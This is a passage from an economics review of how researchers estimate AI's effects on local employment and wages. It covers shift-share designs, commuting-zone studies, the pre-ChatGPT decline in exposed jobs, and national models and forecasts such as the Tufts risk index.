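Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think industry shares can still be useful. Researchers who study changes in trade policy use them without claiming that the policy was random, and argue only that nothing else affected the same industries at the same time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest making the China study more convincing by keeping only industries where there is good reason to think Chinese producers had become more competitive.

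Office-job shares are extremely generic, so they also reflect exposure to changes other than AI. The table lists such changes since 2020 that would have affected places with many office jobs, and the error each could cause in an estimate of AI's effect.

| Change | Link to office jobs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic hiring, then technology layoffs | Information firms hired heavily, then cut back | Exaggerates losses if the study starts near the 2022 hiring peak |
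| Higher interest rates from March 2022 | Can reduce investment in technology firms, but also in construction | Could go either way |
| Remote work | Office workers can move away and spend their wages elsewhere | Exaggerates losses in large metros |
| High housing costs | Push people out of places such as San Jose | Exaggerates losses in expensive metros |
| US tax change from 2022 | Firms had to spread deductions for software developers' pay over five years | Exaggerates losses where developers cluster |

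A tailored share for AI would have to be much narrower than the office share. For example, suppose the maker of a popular insurance-claims program adds an AI system that settles claims automatically. The share of local workers whose employers already used the program would measure exposure to the new system, and higher interest rates would be less likely to hurt those employers more than their rivals. The resulting estimate would be more credible, but it would cover only claims clerks.

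### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

Many studies treat the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start of the AI shock. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested whether that date fits the data. Their main source is monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, which record each claimant's state and which of 22 broad occupation groups the person last worked in. They calculate unemployment risk for each group as:

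risk = 4 × claimants in one week / (4 × claimants in one week + people employed)

Multiplying by four is meant to turn a weekly count into a monthly one. It probably overstates the risk, because many people claim for several weeks in a row, but it shouldn't affect the timing much.

Workers in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk of unemployment than others. The gap began to narrow sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After the launch, risk in the most exposed groups levelled off instead of rising faster. The pattern was the same with ability-based scores and with data on the use of Claude.

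An earlier AI tool is unlikely to explain why unemployment risk rose early. GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, became publicly available in June 2022 and might have affected programmers, but the risk also rose early among office clerks, engineers and legal workers.

The table gives average unemployment risk for some of the groups.

| Occupation group | Average exposure | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
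|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Business and finance | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Legal | 0.49 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Arts and entertainment | 0.47 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Much of the increase after 2022 looks like a return to normal after an unusually good year for workers. Of the 22 groups, only computing, legal, and arts and entertainment had a higher risk in 2023–25 than before the pandemic. All three are among the six most exposed groups, so AI may have had some effect.

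Frank and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to find the dates when the trend changed. It picked April 2022 for every level of exposure, including the lowest. That date is less precise than it looks, because in the most exposed groups the last four breaks are exactly 12 months apart, the shortest gap the procedure allowed.

Interest rates could account for most of the narrowing. In a regression that allows the exposure gap to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, unemployment risk is 66% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one when the rate is zero, but only 19% lower when it is 5%. Without that link, the regression shows a large and statistically significant rise in risk for exposed occupations after ChatGPT, which disappears when the link is included. But the rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's launch, so the data can hardly separate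 the effect of interest rates from that of ChatGPT, and the researchers don't claim that interest rates were the cause.

Unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits. To study them, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier ones to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release for the classes of 2021 and 2022. These recent graduates were also underrepresented in highly paid jobs overall, which suggests the market for graduates was weak for reasons other than AI.

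The third source is 3 million university syllabi. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills found jobs faster than others. If AI had made those skills worthless, these graduates would more likely have taken longer to find jobs. However, the differences are small, and students who chose such courses may have had other advantages.

Evidence from job advertisements supports the same conclusion. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined postings using a different exposure measure. According to Frank and colleagues' summary, postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT, and junior and senior postings fell at similar rates.

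### What the early decline means for local estimates

In Alaska, California and Washington, unemployment risk for computing workers rose after the launch, contrary to the national pattern, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there. California and Washington contain San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle, which rank highest on most maps of AI exposure. The national averages count each state equally, so these two states have no more influence than Wyoming and Vermont.

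California's figures are poor, though. The state reported no computing claimants in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020, which can only be a gap in the records. Leaving out California and three other states with incomplete data doesn't change the national timing, but it removes the state where an effect of AI would matter most. State data also can't show whether the increase in Washington was in Seattle or elsewhere.

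A decline that began before ChatGPT's release makes it hard to say how much of the later decline is due to AI. Suppose employment in office metros falls by one point relative to other places in the eight months before the release, and by two more over the next 32 months. A study that starts in November 2022 will attribute two points to AI. That is correct if the earlier decline would have stopped on its own. If it would have continued at the same rate, office metros would have lost another four points without AI, so AI would seem to have saved jobs.

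The study is strong evidence against using ChatGPT's release as a clean starting date, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect after 2022. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, and people who never found a first job don't appear in the claims data. The results also can't predict the effects of newer systems, because the claims data end in October 2025 and AI agents have become much better at freelance projects since then. Frank and colleagues describe their finding as a statement about the past, not a forecast.

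### Aftereffects of earlier computerisation

Shocks from decades ago may affect an estimate of AI's effects. *Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration* (Jaeger, Ruist and Stuhler, 2018) describes this problem for immigration, where the same American cities receive many migrants decade after decade. New arrivals may lower local wages at first, and wages then recover as the local economy adjusts. A city with many new arrivals is usually also still recovering from the previous wave, so a simple regression mixes the new fall in wages with the recovery from the earlier one.

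If β is the immediate effect of a shock, θ is the delayed effect of the previous one, and ρ measures how closely the new shock follows the old one across places, the regression estimates approximately:

β + ρθ

Suppose the immediate effect is −1.0 and the later recovery is +0.7. If ρ is 0.97, the estimate is −0.32, less than a third of the true immediate effect. With a stronger recovery, the estimate could be positive. A ρ this high is realistic for immigration. For the period since 1980, Jaeger and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the instrument and its value a decade earlier.

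Computers and office software changed many of the jobs that AI can now do. If towns with many clerks are still losing clerical jobs because of older software, θ is negative and the estimate will overstate the harm from AI. In professional hubs, the estimate may understate it. If computers increased the demand for engineers and analysts and that demand is still growing, the growth will hide some of the jobs that AI displaces.

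According to Jaeger and colleagues, the design is safe if the national shifts in one period are unrelated to those in the next, or if shocks have no delayed effects. AI is unlikely to meet the first condition, even if earlier computerisation had no lasting effects, because each new generation of models tends to affect the same office work. A study of AI's effects in 2028 would also measure how places were still adjusting to the AI of 2026.

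### Choosing a remedy

Like the China study, an AI study could use older shares, such as those from 2019, before the pandemic changed where people worked. But older shares don't solve the problem of delayed effects. A city that had many office jobs in 1990 was exposed to both office software and AI, so going further back doesn't separate the two shocks. Borusyak and colleagues add that very old shares predict current exposure less well.

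Jaeger and colleagues propose measuring the old and new shocks separately and putting both in the regression. This worked for the 1970s, when migrants began to come from different countries than before. The immediate effect on wages was more negative than the standard method suggested, and a recovery from the 1960s wave partly offset it. They could not do the same for later decades because the countries of origin changed too little.

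For AI, the second measure could combine the same local shares with scores for older automation. In the invented example of areas A and B, the two sets of scores rank the areas in opposite order, so a regression with enough such areas could separate the effects of AI from those of older automation. This would be much harder for clerks, who score 0.70 on both.

To control for the other shocks, researchers can also include an area's share of technology jobs, its share of jobs that people can do remotely, its housing costs and its growth before 2020. Each control needs a separate coefficient for each period, because high housing costs, for example, may have had little effect in 2019 and a large one in 2022. These controls are worth including, but they overlap heavily with AI exposure, so, like the control for the office share, they leave little variation in exposure to compare.

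Comparing workers within the same firm removes more of the causes of job loss other than AI. If a bank's sales are falling, both its analysts and its security guards may lose jobs, and comparing the two groups in the same month removes the effect they share. It doesn't remove shocks that hit only one group, such as the tax change for software developers. It also misses the effects on banks that close and on nearby businesses such as cafés. A within-firm comparison is useful for checking whether AI is displacing workers, but it can't estimate β for a whole commuting zone.

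Comparing different firms is less convincing. Frank and colleagues discuss work by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), who found that, starting in 2023, junior employment fell at firms that advertised generative-AI jobs relative to firms that didn't. But in the same data, junior employment had already stopped keeping up with senior employment by mid-2022.

Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation removes shocks that affect both equally. But firms often respond to a downturn by not hiring, which hurts young people most whether or not AI is involved. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find among young workers remains after they account for exposure to interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education, which is consistent with a weak job market for all graduates.

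A stronger version would compare the age gap in exposed occupations with the gap in other occupations that also recruit graduates, within the same commuting zone. A general hiring freeze would widen both gaps, while AI should mainly widen the gap in exposed occupations. This is probably the best of these designs for detecting early displacement, but it misses losses that young and experienced workers share. For example, if AI displaced one in ten accountants at every age, the age gap would not change.

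## What commuting-zone studies of AI have found

Two studies have applied the China study's design to AI, using the same 722 commuting zones. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) covers 2000 to 2020, and *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) covers 2010 to 2021. Both found that employment did worse where AI adoption was higher. Both periods ended before ChatGPT came out, so "AI" here means older systems such as targeted advertising and machine vision.

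### Counting AI specialists, 2000 to 2020

Nobody recorded how many firms in each zone used AI in 2000 or 2010, so Bonfiglioli and colleagues counted the specialists such firms would have needed. They started with O*NET's list of 157 software products that employers often ask for in job advertisements. With help from computer scientists, they picked 54 that people use to handle large datasets or run machine learning. They then looked for occupations in which employers often require at least two of these products and workers train through degrees in computing, mathematics, statistics or operations research. This excluded economists because they train in social science, although many use the same software.

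This left 19 occupations. Some, such as data scientists and statisticians, have an obvious link to AI. Others, such as web developers, network administrators and computer support staff, often have nothing to do with it. A zone's AI adoption over a decade is:

adoption_i = (AI-related jobs at the end − AI-related jobs at the start) / all jobs in 2000

A thriving zone hires more people of every kind, including programmers, which would make AI look good for employment. The instrument is meant to remove such local booms:

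predicted adoption_i = Σ_k s_ik g_k

The share s_ik is industry k's share of the zone's jobs in 1980. The shift g_k is the national growth in AI-related jobs in that industry over the decade, divided by the industry's total employment in 2000. Among the 188 industries, the shifts were largest in computer systems design and software publishing. Predicted adoption was high on the West Coast, in parts of Texas and Arizona, and in large cities such as Boston, New York and Chicago.

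The estimated effect of adoption on the share of the population with a job is −1.59, with a standard error of 0.38. Where adoption was one standard deviation higher, the employment rate grew by about one percentage point less over the decade, which is large compared with the average rise of 3.1 points. In a zone with 200,000 residents, of whom 100,000 work, the estimate implies that 1,000 additional AI-related jobs were associated with about 3,200 fewer jobs overall, relative to other zones. As in the China study, most of the lost employment (75%) shows up as people outside the labour force, and the rest as unemployment.

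These estimates come from the February 2024 draft by Bonfiglioli and colleagues. The final version, published in the journal Economic Policy in 2025, has the same main finding.

The losses fell on people without a bachelor's degree. Employment rose in the best-paid tenth of occupations, fell in the tenth just below, and fell most in the bottom two-fifths. Graduates in science and technology jobs gained, but part of that gain results from the method. Adoption is measured by the growth of 19 technical occupations, so a zone with high adoption has gained technical jobs by definition.

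### Counting firms that use AI, 2010 to 2021

Huang measures adoption with a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. Huang averages the five adoption rates for each of 47 industries. The highest average, in data processing and hosting, was only 6%. A zone's exposure is the average of these industry rates, weighted by the zone's industry mix in 2010, when Huang assumes no firm used AI.

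The instrument combines AI adoption by European Union firms in 27 industries with each zone's job shares from 1990, before computer networks had reshaped local economies. As in the China study, the foreign data are meant to exclude booms in American demand.

An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the employment rate of working-age people by 0.976 percentage points. The gap between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure was 1.25 points. Annual wages fell by 2.34% per standard deviation, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for hourly wages is not significant, so the study is much better evidence about jobs than about pay.

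Huang also ran a falsification test, checking whether exposure in 2010–2021 was associated with employment changes from 1980 to 2010. The coefficient was 2.2, with a standard error of 4.7, compared with −7.5 for the study period. If exposed zones had been declining at the later pace since 1980, the coefficient would have been about −20, which the test clearly rules out. It doesn't rule out a decline that began in the 2000s, because gains in the 1980s and 1990s could have offset it.

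The two studies agree about education but not about age.

| Group | Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2000–2020 | Huang, 2010–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Loss | Loss, weak evidence |
| Services | Loss | Loss in low-skill services only |
| Up to about 25 | Small loss, weak evidence | Large loss |
| About 25 to 45 | Nearly 90% of the total loss | No clear effect |
| Over about 45 | No clear effect | Loss |
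| Bachelor's degree | No clear effect overall | No clear effect |
| No bachelor's degree | Loss | Loss, mainly among high-school graduates |

Different denominators may explain part of the disagreement. Huang divides employment in each age group by the number of people in that group, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues divide it by the zone's whole population. By their measure, employment of 25-to-44-year-olds falls when a zone's population ages, even if no one in that group loses a job. Neither set of age results is a safe basis for a forecast.

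### Are the effects too large to come from AI?

Huang's commuting zones differ very little in adoption. One standard deviation is about 0.13 percentage points, or 1.3 firms per thousand, averaged over five technologies. If no firm used more than one of them, that would mean 6.5 additional adopters per thousand firms. The fall in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation difference is about 14 jobs per thousand, assuming 70% of working-age people have jobs. Adopters of average size could not have cut that many jobs even if they had dismissed everyone. They may have been much larger than average, or have taken business from local competitors. Otherwise, exposure must reflect some other difference between the zones.

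Bonfiglioli and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. To check that their list of occupations wasn't too broad, they repeated the analysis with data scientists alone, who made up 0.01% of national employment in 2020. One standard deviation of adoption again lowered the employment rate by one percentage point. They take this as reassurance, but it implies that each additional data scientist in the zone with 200,000 residents was associated with about 35 fewer jobs. More plausibly, data scientists and the full list both indicate where technology companies were growing, and something about those zones, perhaps including AI, was bad for less educated workers.

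### How the designs hold up

The table applies the checks from the two previous sections.

| Check | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Industries in the instrument | 188, over two decades | 27, over one period |
| Source of the shifts | US growth in AI-related jobs | AI use by EU firms |
| Standard errors | Clustered by state, plus a shift-based method | Clustered by state |
| Robots and Chinese imports | Controlled | Controlled |
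| Software and computers | Controlled in extra tests | Not controlled |
| Earlier employment trends | No significant link, 1980–2000 | No significant link, 1980–2010 |

Huang's design has at most 27 effective shocks, and the actual number will be lower because some industries employ far more people than others. The China study had 58 even after Borusyak and colleagues combined related products. Clustering standard errors by state is also a poor safeguard with so few industries, as Adão and colleagues' placebo experiment showed. If Huang's confidence interval widened by 24%, the average for the China study under Adão and colleagues' correction, the employment effect would be borderline significant at the 5% level. If it widened by 65%, as under the strict version of the correction, the effect would no longer be significant.

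Bonfiglioli and colleagues have stronger evidence here. They also calculated standard errors with Borusyak and colleagues' method, and the interval hardly changed. Their shifts are very uneven, with a standard deviation almost five times the mean, so a few technology industries could have driven the result. To test this, they dropped the tenth of industries with the largest shifts, which also removed many of the firms that make AI rather than only use it. The new estimate was −1.95, close to the original but less precise.

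Their shifts are harder to defend as random because they come from the United States itself, so anything that made American software firms grow, AI or not, raises the instrument in software towns. The leave-one-out version excludes each zone's own jobs from the national figures, which removes the zone's influence on its own instrument but not the influence of a national technology boom. It gives an estimate of −2.22, significant only at the 10% level. Huang's European shifts avoid the influence of causes specific to the United States, but not of worldwide ones.

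The scale of Bonfiglioli and colleagues' instrument is also odd, because each additional AI-related job it predicts went with 9.6 actual ones. That figure would be close to one if a zone's old industry mix were a good guide to its growth in technical jobs. A constant scaling error would not affect the −1.59 estimate. But the mismatch could also mean that technical jobs concentrated in a few hubs far more than those hubs' industry mix can explain, which would make it harder to say what the instrument measures.

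The estimate's negative sign is much more reliable than its size, which changes a great deal with the controls. Adding controls for population, education, industry mix, robots and imports moves the estimate from −0.67 to −1.59. Some adjustment makes sense because zones that gained technical jobs probably had more graduates, whose employment held up for other reasons. Comparing each zone only with itself across the two decades gives −1.30, and allowing every state its own trend in each decade gives −1.20. Other reasonable choices, such as leaving out zones with extreme adoption, give estimates as large as −3.19.

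### Separating AI from other digital technology

Firms that adopt AI usually have plenty of other software already. Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore controlled for local growth in software, computers and communications equipment, one at a time. The effect of AI stayed between −1.58 and −1.74, and the other technologies had small effects that were mostly close to zero or positive. This is useful evidence that the result doesn't simply reflect the spread of computers. But the controls track how much equipment each industry owned, so they would miss other things that come with a growing technology sector, such as high pay for a few people and rising rents.

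Huang doesn't control for software or computers, and relies on 1990 job shares to separate their effects from those of AI. But old shares may not separate one wave of technology from the next, a problem Jaeger and colleagues describe for waves of immigration.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) ran into this difficulty with national data. It compares the same occupation across industries to test whether jobs that mostly involve carrying out tasks, rather than judging the results, shrank more in industries that already used AI before 2022. Across broad sectors, it found a significant effect for one measure of AI use in one time window, but could not separate AI adoption from digital adoption in general. Across 198 narrower industries, it measured AI use by the share of AI specialists among workers in 2016 and found no effect. That measure closely resembles the one Bonfiglioli and colleagues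 used. The industry differences on which both commuting-zone studies depend may therefore be weak evidence about AI in particular.

### Why the losses don't match today's exposure maps

San Francisco, Seattle, Washington, New York and Boston had high exposure in Huang's data, and most of them are also near the top of Indeed Hiring Lab's 2026 list. The commuting-zone studies find that factory workers and people in low-skill services lost work, whereas today's exposure scores are highest for programmers, analysts and other office workers, many of whom have degrees.

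Some of the mismatch comes from the labels. Huang's "low-skill services" include the information industry, real estate and administrative support as well as shops and restaurants. The "middle-skill" occupations, which also lost jobs, combine office staff with builders, factory workers and drivers. Losses among clerks could be hidden in either group. The labels don't explain the mismatch for professionals, since graduates as a whole show no clear loss in either study.

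The technology was also different. Machine vision can inspect parts on a production line, and guided vehicles replace people who move boxes. Adoption in Huang's survey was high among makers of machinery, paper, plastics and transport equipment, none of which employs mainly office workers. That helps explain why Pittsburgh and San Antonio appear among the most exposed places.

It doesn't explain Bonfiglioli and colleagues' results. Nearly all the effect they find comes from adoption outside manufacturing, yet manufacturing accounts for 45% of the lost jobs. They suggest that industries affect one another through supply chains, and that workers move between sectors. A simpler possibility is that a growing technology sector pushed up rents and wages until some factories moved or closed. Neither study controls for housing costs. If so, the lost factory jobs were a side effect of local technology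 booms, and AI displaced few of those workers directly.

High exposure also doesn't necessarily mean job loss. Employers may have hired more of the workers whose jobs AI speeds up, which would fit the gains at the top of the pay scale. In that case, both studies could be right about the past and today's maps could be right about whose work is changing, but neither the studies nor the maps would show who will lose a job.

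### Why older results may not carry over to generative AI

Before ChatGPT, a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire people to build or run it. Now an office manager can buy a subscription. Counting specialists therefore misses much of today's adoption, and Bonfiglioli and colleagues' own model shows that the measure could even move in the wrong direction. In simplified form, the number of AI specialists is:

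H = c (1 − a) A

In the equation H = c(1 − a)A, A is the amount of AI that firms use, a is the share of the work of producing that AI that software does by itself, and c is a constant. When firms start with almost no AI, an increase in A must raise H, so the measure makes sense for 2000 to 2020. But suppose A doubles while a rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Then H falls by 20%, from 0.5cA to 0.4cA, where A is the original amount. If San Jose's software firms replaced programmers with coding agents, the measure would show a fall in AI adoption.

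Survey data on firms don't have that problem, but an adoption rate from 2021 measures the use of older products, such as voice recognition. Huang points out that the study does not focus on generative AI and suggests applying the same framework to it once there are enough data.

Even within generative AI, the jobs exposed change as the technology develops. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) updates each occupation's exposure score with every generation of the technology, from chatbots to reasoning models and agents, and compares occupations whose exposure rose by different amounts. Total employment was flat, but the make-up of the workforce changed. Part of the estimated effect came from young people's employment holding up in health care and other in-person services, where exposure barely changed. Only two quarters of the study's data cover the period of AI agents.

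The workers affected now also differ from those affected in the earlier studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations has widened steadily since they first described it. In Bonfiglioli and colleagues' data, workers under 25 lost little. Huang found large losses among young people in zones with adopting industries, but they did not necessarily work in exposed occupations. Those losses also extended to people over 45, for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap. A forecast for office workers that used a response coefficient β from Huang or from Bonfiglioli and colleagues would reproduce the older pattern.

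### Generative AI in Beijing's neighbourhoods

The most detailed local study of generative AI so far is *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They matched about 5 million job advertisements, dating from 2018 to 2024, to standard occupations and had five AI models score each occupation's exposure to generative AI. They then calculated the average exposure of advertised jobs in each of 1,383 neighbourhoods. Exposure was highest in the technology district of Zhongguancun, on Financial Street and in the central business district.

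The main analysis compares advertised wages before and after ChatGPT's release, using exposure measured in 2018 so that later hiring can't affect it. After the release, wages fell by about 14% per standard deviation of exposure. The fall was 17.5% in 2023, but in 2024 it was smaller and not statistically significant. More and less exposed neighbourhoods had similar wage trends in 2020 and 2021. The result held after controlling for China's crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from Covid and the property slump. Employers in the exposed neighbourhoods kept advertising more jobs for highly educated people.

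The timing is a weak point because average advertised pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China at launch, so the release date is only a rough marker of when Beijing's firms began using such tools. Advertised pay can also fall because firms recruit for different jobs, even if no employee takes a pay cut.

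As a second test, He and colleagues used a shift-share instrument that combines each neighbourhood's 2018 mix of 18 industries with each industry's average exposure in Beijing's other neighbourhoods. It gives a wage effect of −0.436 log points, nearly three times the main estimate of −0.151. But the instrument failed a test for parallel trends (p = 0.004), meaning that neighbourhoods with high and low predicted exposure were already diverging before ChatGPT. He and colleagues advise caution about this estimate. The instrument has few shifts, and none comes from outside the city, so it has no independent shock like Chinese productivity growth in the trade study.

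Even a sound estimate for Beijing would be hard to use in an American forecast. Many people work in one neighbourhood and live in another, so a neighbourhood is not a labour market. The study also measures pay in new vacancies, not how many people lost jobs or whether they found work elsewhere in the city.

### An urban-rural study without real places

In *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) appear to offer what an American forecaster needs, a single regression that includes both AI and older automation and lets their effects differ between urban and rural areas. Using data on 120 regions over six years, they report that automation lowers employment, especially in rural regions, while AI raises wages by about 2.6% to 2.8% per standard deviation and has almost no effect on employment.

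However, they describe the panel as an "illustrative calibration", name no country or source survey, and say that the framework could apply to any country. Their numbers therefore show how the calculation works but are not evidence about real towns. The design is still useful because, with actual data, an urban interaction would show whether the same exposure leads to more job losses in a small town than in a city with many other employers.

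### American evidence since ChatGPT

American data by area are still scarce for this period. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) links unemployment benefit claims to exposure scores. It found no statewide rise in claims from AI-exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. This is valuable because California has several of the most exposed metros and Frank and colleagues' records for the state had large gaps. *Technical Appendix Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* (2026) describes how the lab also compared claims from more and less exposed groups before and after the release. But a statewide figure can hide a rise in one county, and claims data again miss many new graduates.

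*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) is a forecast for five American metros with about 11% of the country's non-farm jobs. It combines job counts from May 2024 with assumed speeds of AI adoption, which are based partly on layoff notices, job postings and reports of AI investment. It also adjusts for remote workers, whose employers may adopt AI faster than firms where they live. Because it doesn't measure outcomes, its projections aren't evidence that AI has displaced anyone in those metros.

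National studies disagree about whether AI has reduced the amount of exposed work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several that find falling demand for exposed work. It also cites Johnston and Makridis (2025), who found that employment and total pay rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaces workers more directly. A central objection to the studies that find losses is that exposed jobs are also more sensitive to the state of the economy.

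A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, tests that objection for interest rates. It compares early-career and older workers in the same industries and finds that hiring of the younger group dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but they don't seem to explain the sudden drop in hiring at the most exposed firms. The Bureau publishes the underlying data by county, industry and age, so a researcher could repeat the comparison within each commuting zone.

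## Turning exposure into a number of lost jobs

Even with a reliable estimate of β for generative AI, a forecaster could not work out how many jobs the country will lose, because β measures only how more exposed places fare relative to less exposed ones. The national total also depends on the gains and losses that all places share.

### Why the gap between areas isn't the total

In the earlier invented example, areas A and B had language-model exposures of 0.43 and 0.34. Suppose AI displaces workers at 10% of exposure, which lowers employment by 4.3% in A and 3.4% in B. AI might also change employment by the same amount everywhere. If it makes insurance and software cheaper, households in both areas have more money for restaurants and haircuts, which might add two percentage points to employment in each. If people across the country cut their spending because they fear for their jobs, both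 areas might lose two points on top of the displacement.

| Effect common to both areas | Change in A | Change in B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.3% | −3.4% | 0.9 points | −3.85% |
| Gain of two points | −2.3% | −1.4% | 0.9 points | −1.85% |
| Loss of two points | −6.3% | −5.4% | 0.9 points | −5.85% |

A regression gives the same β in all three cases, because it divides the gap in employment (0.9 points) by the gap in exposure (0.09). But if the areas are the same size, the total loss in the third case is more than three times the loss in the second case.

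The constant γ doesn't isolate the common effect either, because it also includes the effects of interest rates, population ageing and anything else that changed employment everywhere in those years.

Jobs that move between areas cause a different error. Suppose A and B each have 100,000 jobs, and a company that adopts AI moves 450 jobs from A to B. Employment falls by 0.45% in A and rises by 0.45% in B, so the gap is again 0.9 points, although the country has lost no jobs. A forecaster who multiplied β by average exposure would predict a loss of 7,700 jobs.

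### Huang's national model

Economists can estimate the common effect with a general equilibrium model, a set of equations for the whole economy in which prices, wages and spending adjust to one another. Huang built one to go with the commuting-zone estimates from the previous section.

In this model, a firm can pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which does some tasks more cheaply than workers. Only the more productive firms sell enough to make this worthwhile. Adopting firms need fewer people for the tasks AI takes over, but their lower prices bring in more sales, so they need more people for the remaining tasks. Profits rise, and households spend part of the extra income on local services that only people can provide. Most of the displacement happens in zones with many adopting firms. The extra income reaches every zone, because Huang's model distributes it in proportion to wages, so comparing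 zones doesn't measure it.

Huang calibrated the model to match the local estimates exactly, then used it to calculate the national effect. One more adopting firm per thousand changes the national employment rate by between −0.20 and 0.15 percentage points, and wages by between −0.8% and 1%.

Whether AI lowers or raises total employment depends mainly on how much cheaper it is than the workers it replaces. Suppose a company pays someone $100 for a piece of work. If AI can do it for $95, the worker loses $100 of income, while the company and its customers gain only $5 to spend on other things. If AI can do it for $60, they gain $40. When the savings are large enough, the demand they create for other work outweighs the displacement.

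Huang's main calculation assumes savings of 27% and gives a 0.14-point rise in the employment rate. The 27% comes from two experiments, in which AI made people about 40% faster at writing tasks and 15% faster at customer service. Both experiments tested generative AI, while the adoption data cover older systems, so Huang also tried smaller savings.

The local estimate implies that one more adopting firm per thousand lowers a zone's employment rate by 0.75 points relative to other zones. If the national rate rises by 0.14 points, the common effect must be a gain of about 0.89 points. This gain is larger than the loss the regression measures, and it comes entirely from the model. Even Huang's most pessimistic result, a loss of 0.20 points, is only about a quarter of the loss a forecaster would get by applying the local estimate to the whole country.

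Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. In the main calculation, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 5.45% and non-labour income, such as profits, by almost 30%. At that rate, ten more firms per thousand would raise output by more than half, yet in the industry with the highest adoption, about 60 firms per thousand were already using AI by 2021. The implausibly large local estimate is probably the cause, since the model can match it only if each adopting firm has an enormous effect.

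The model also leaves out much of what happens after a layoff. It assumes that all workers have the same skills, can't move to another zone, and can change jobs at no cost. Employment changes only because households choose to work more or less at the going wage, so everyone who looks for a job finds one. Huang notes that the costs of changing jobs could reduce employment in the short run. The model shows that local losses and a national gain can occur together, but its figures are not a sound basis for a forecast.

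### How trade models add national effects

Trade economists build similar models. Cheaper imports lower prices for households everywhere and costs for manufacturers that buy foreign parts. The resulting demand can create jobs in services and exporting industries while towns that make furniture lose jobs. The national result depends heavily on what the model assumes about the labour market. Total employment can't fall much if displaced workers always find other work, however large the gaps between areas, but it can if many of them stop looking.

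Autor and colleagues calculated their figure of 1.5 million fewer manufacturing workers more simply, by applying the local coefficient to the whole country. This assumes that the common effect is zero. A forecaster could do the same for AI, but she should present zero as one of several possible assumptions.

The two shocks also send income to different places. Americans who buy Chinese goods pay producers abroad, and that money supports American jobs only when foreigners spend or invest it in the United States. Payments for AI go largely to American companies, so more of the income stays in the country. But if most of it went to shareholders in San Francisco and New York, the gain would vary by place, and Huang's method of allocating profits would be wrong. A comparison of zones would then include part of the gain and attribute it to the places where the shareholders live.

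Huang also models adoption by industry, whereas most AI forecasts use exposure scores for occupations. In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, Carpena and Galle (2026) built a general equilibrium model, with AI in mind, in which technology changes by occupation. Such a model would fit the exposure scores better.

### The Tufts index, from chatbot logs to lost jobs

Digital Planet's American AI Jobs Risk Index forecasts the number of lost jobs in every metro, but it has no model of the national economy. Its central estimate is that 9.3 million of 151 million jobs are at risk.

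The calculation starts with records of how people use chatbots. For each of O*NET's broader work activities, Digital Planet used data that Anthropic published in September 2025 to estimate in how many American conversations with Claude the user handed the work over to the AI. It added a similar score based on Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot data, giving the two products equal weight. It then divided the total by how often people across the economy do each activity, because 1,000 conversations about a rare activity indicate heavier use than 1,000 about a common one.

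These scores show which activities people automate most, but not how much of the work AI does. The most automated activity could be 2% automated or 50%. Digital Planet assumes that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25% automated and scales all the others to match.

To predict future automation, Digital Planet moves every task the same distance along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near 100%. If a is the automated share of a task, the calculation is:

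a_new / (1 − a_new) = e^step × a_now / (1 − a_now)

The baseline step is 5, which multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. A task that is 1% automated has odds of 1 to 99, so the step raises them to 148 to 99, or 60% automated. The table applies the same formula to other steps.

| Automated now | Step of 3 | Step of 4 | Step of 5 (baseline) | Step of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
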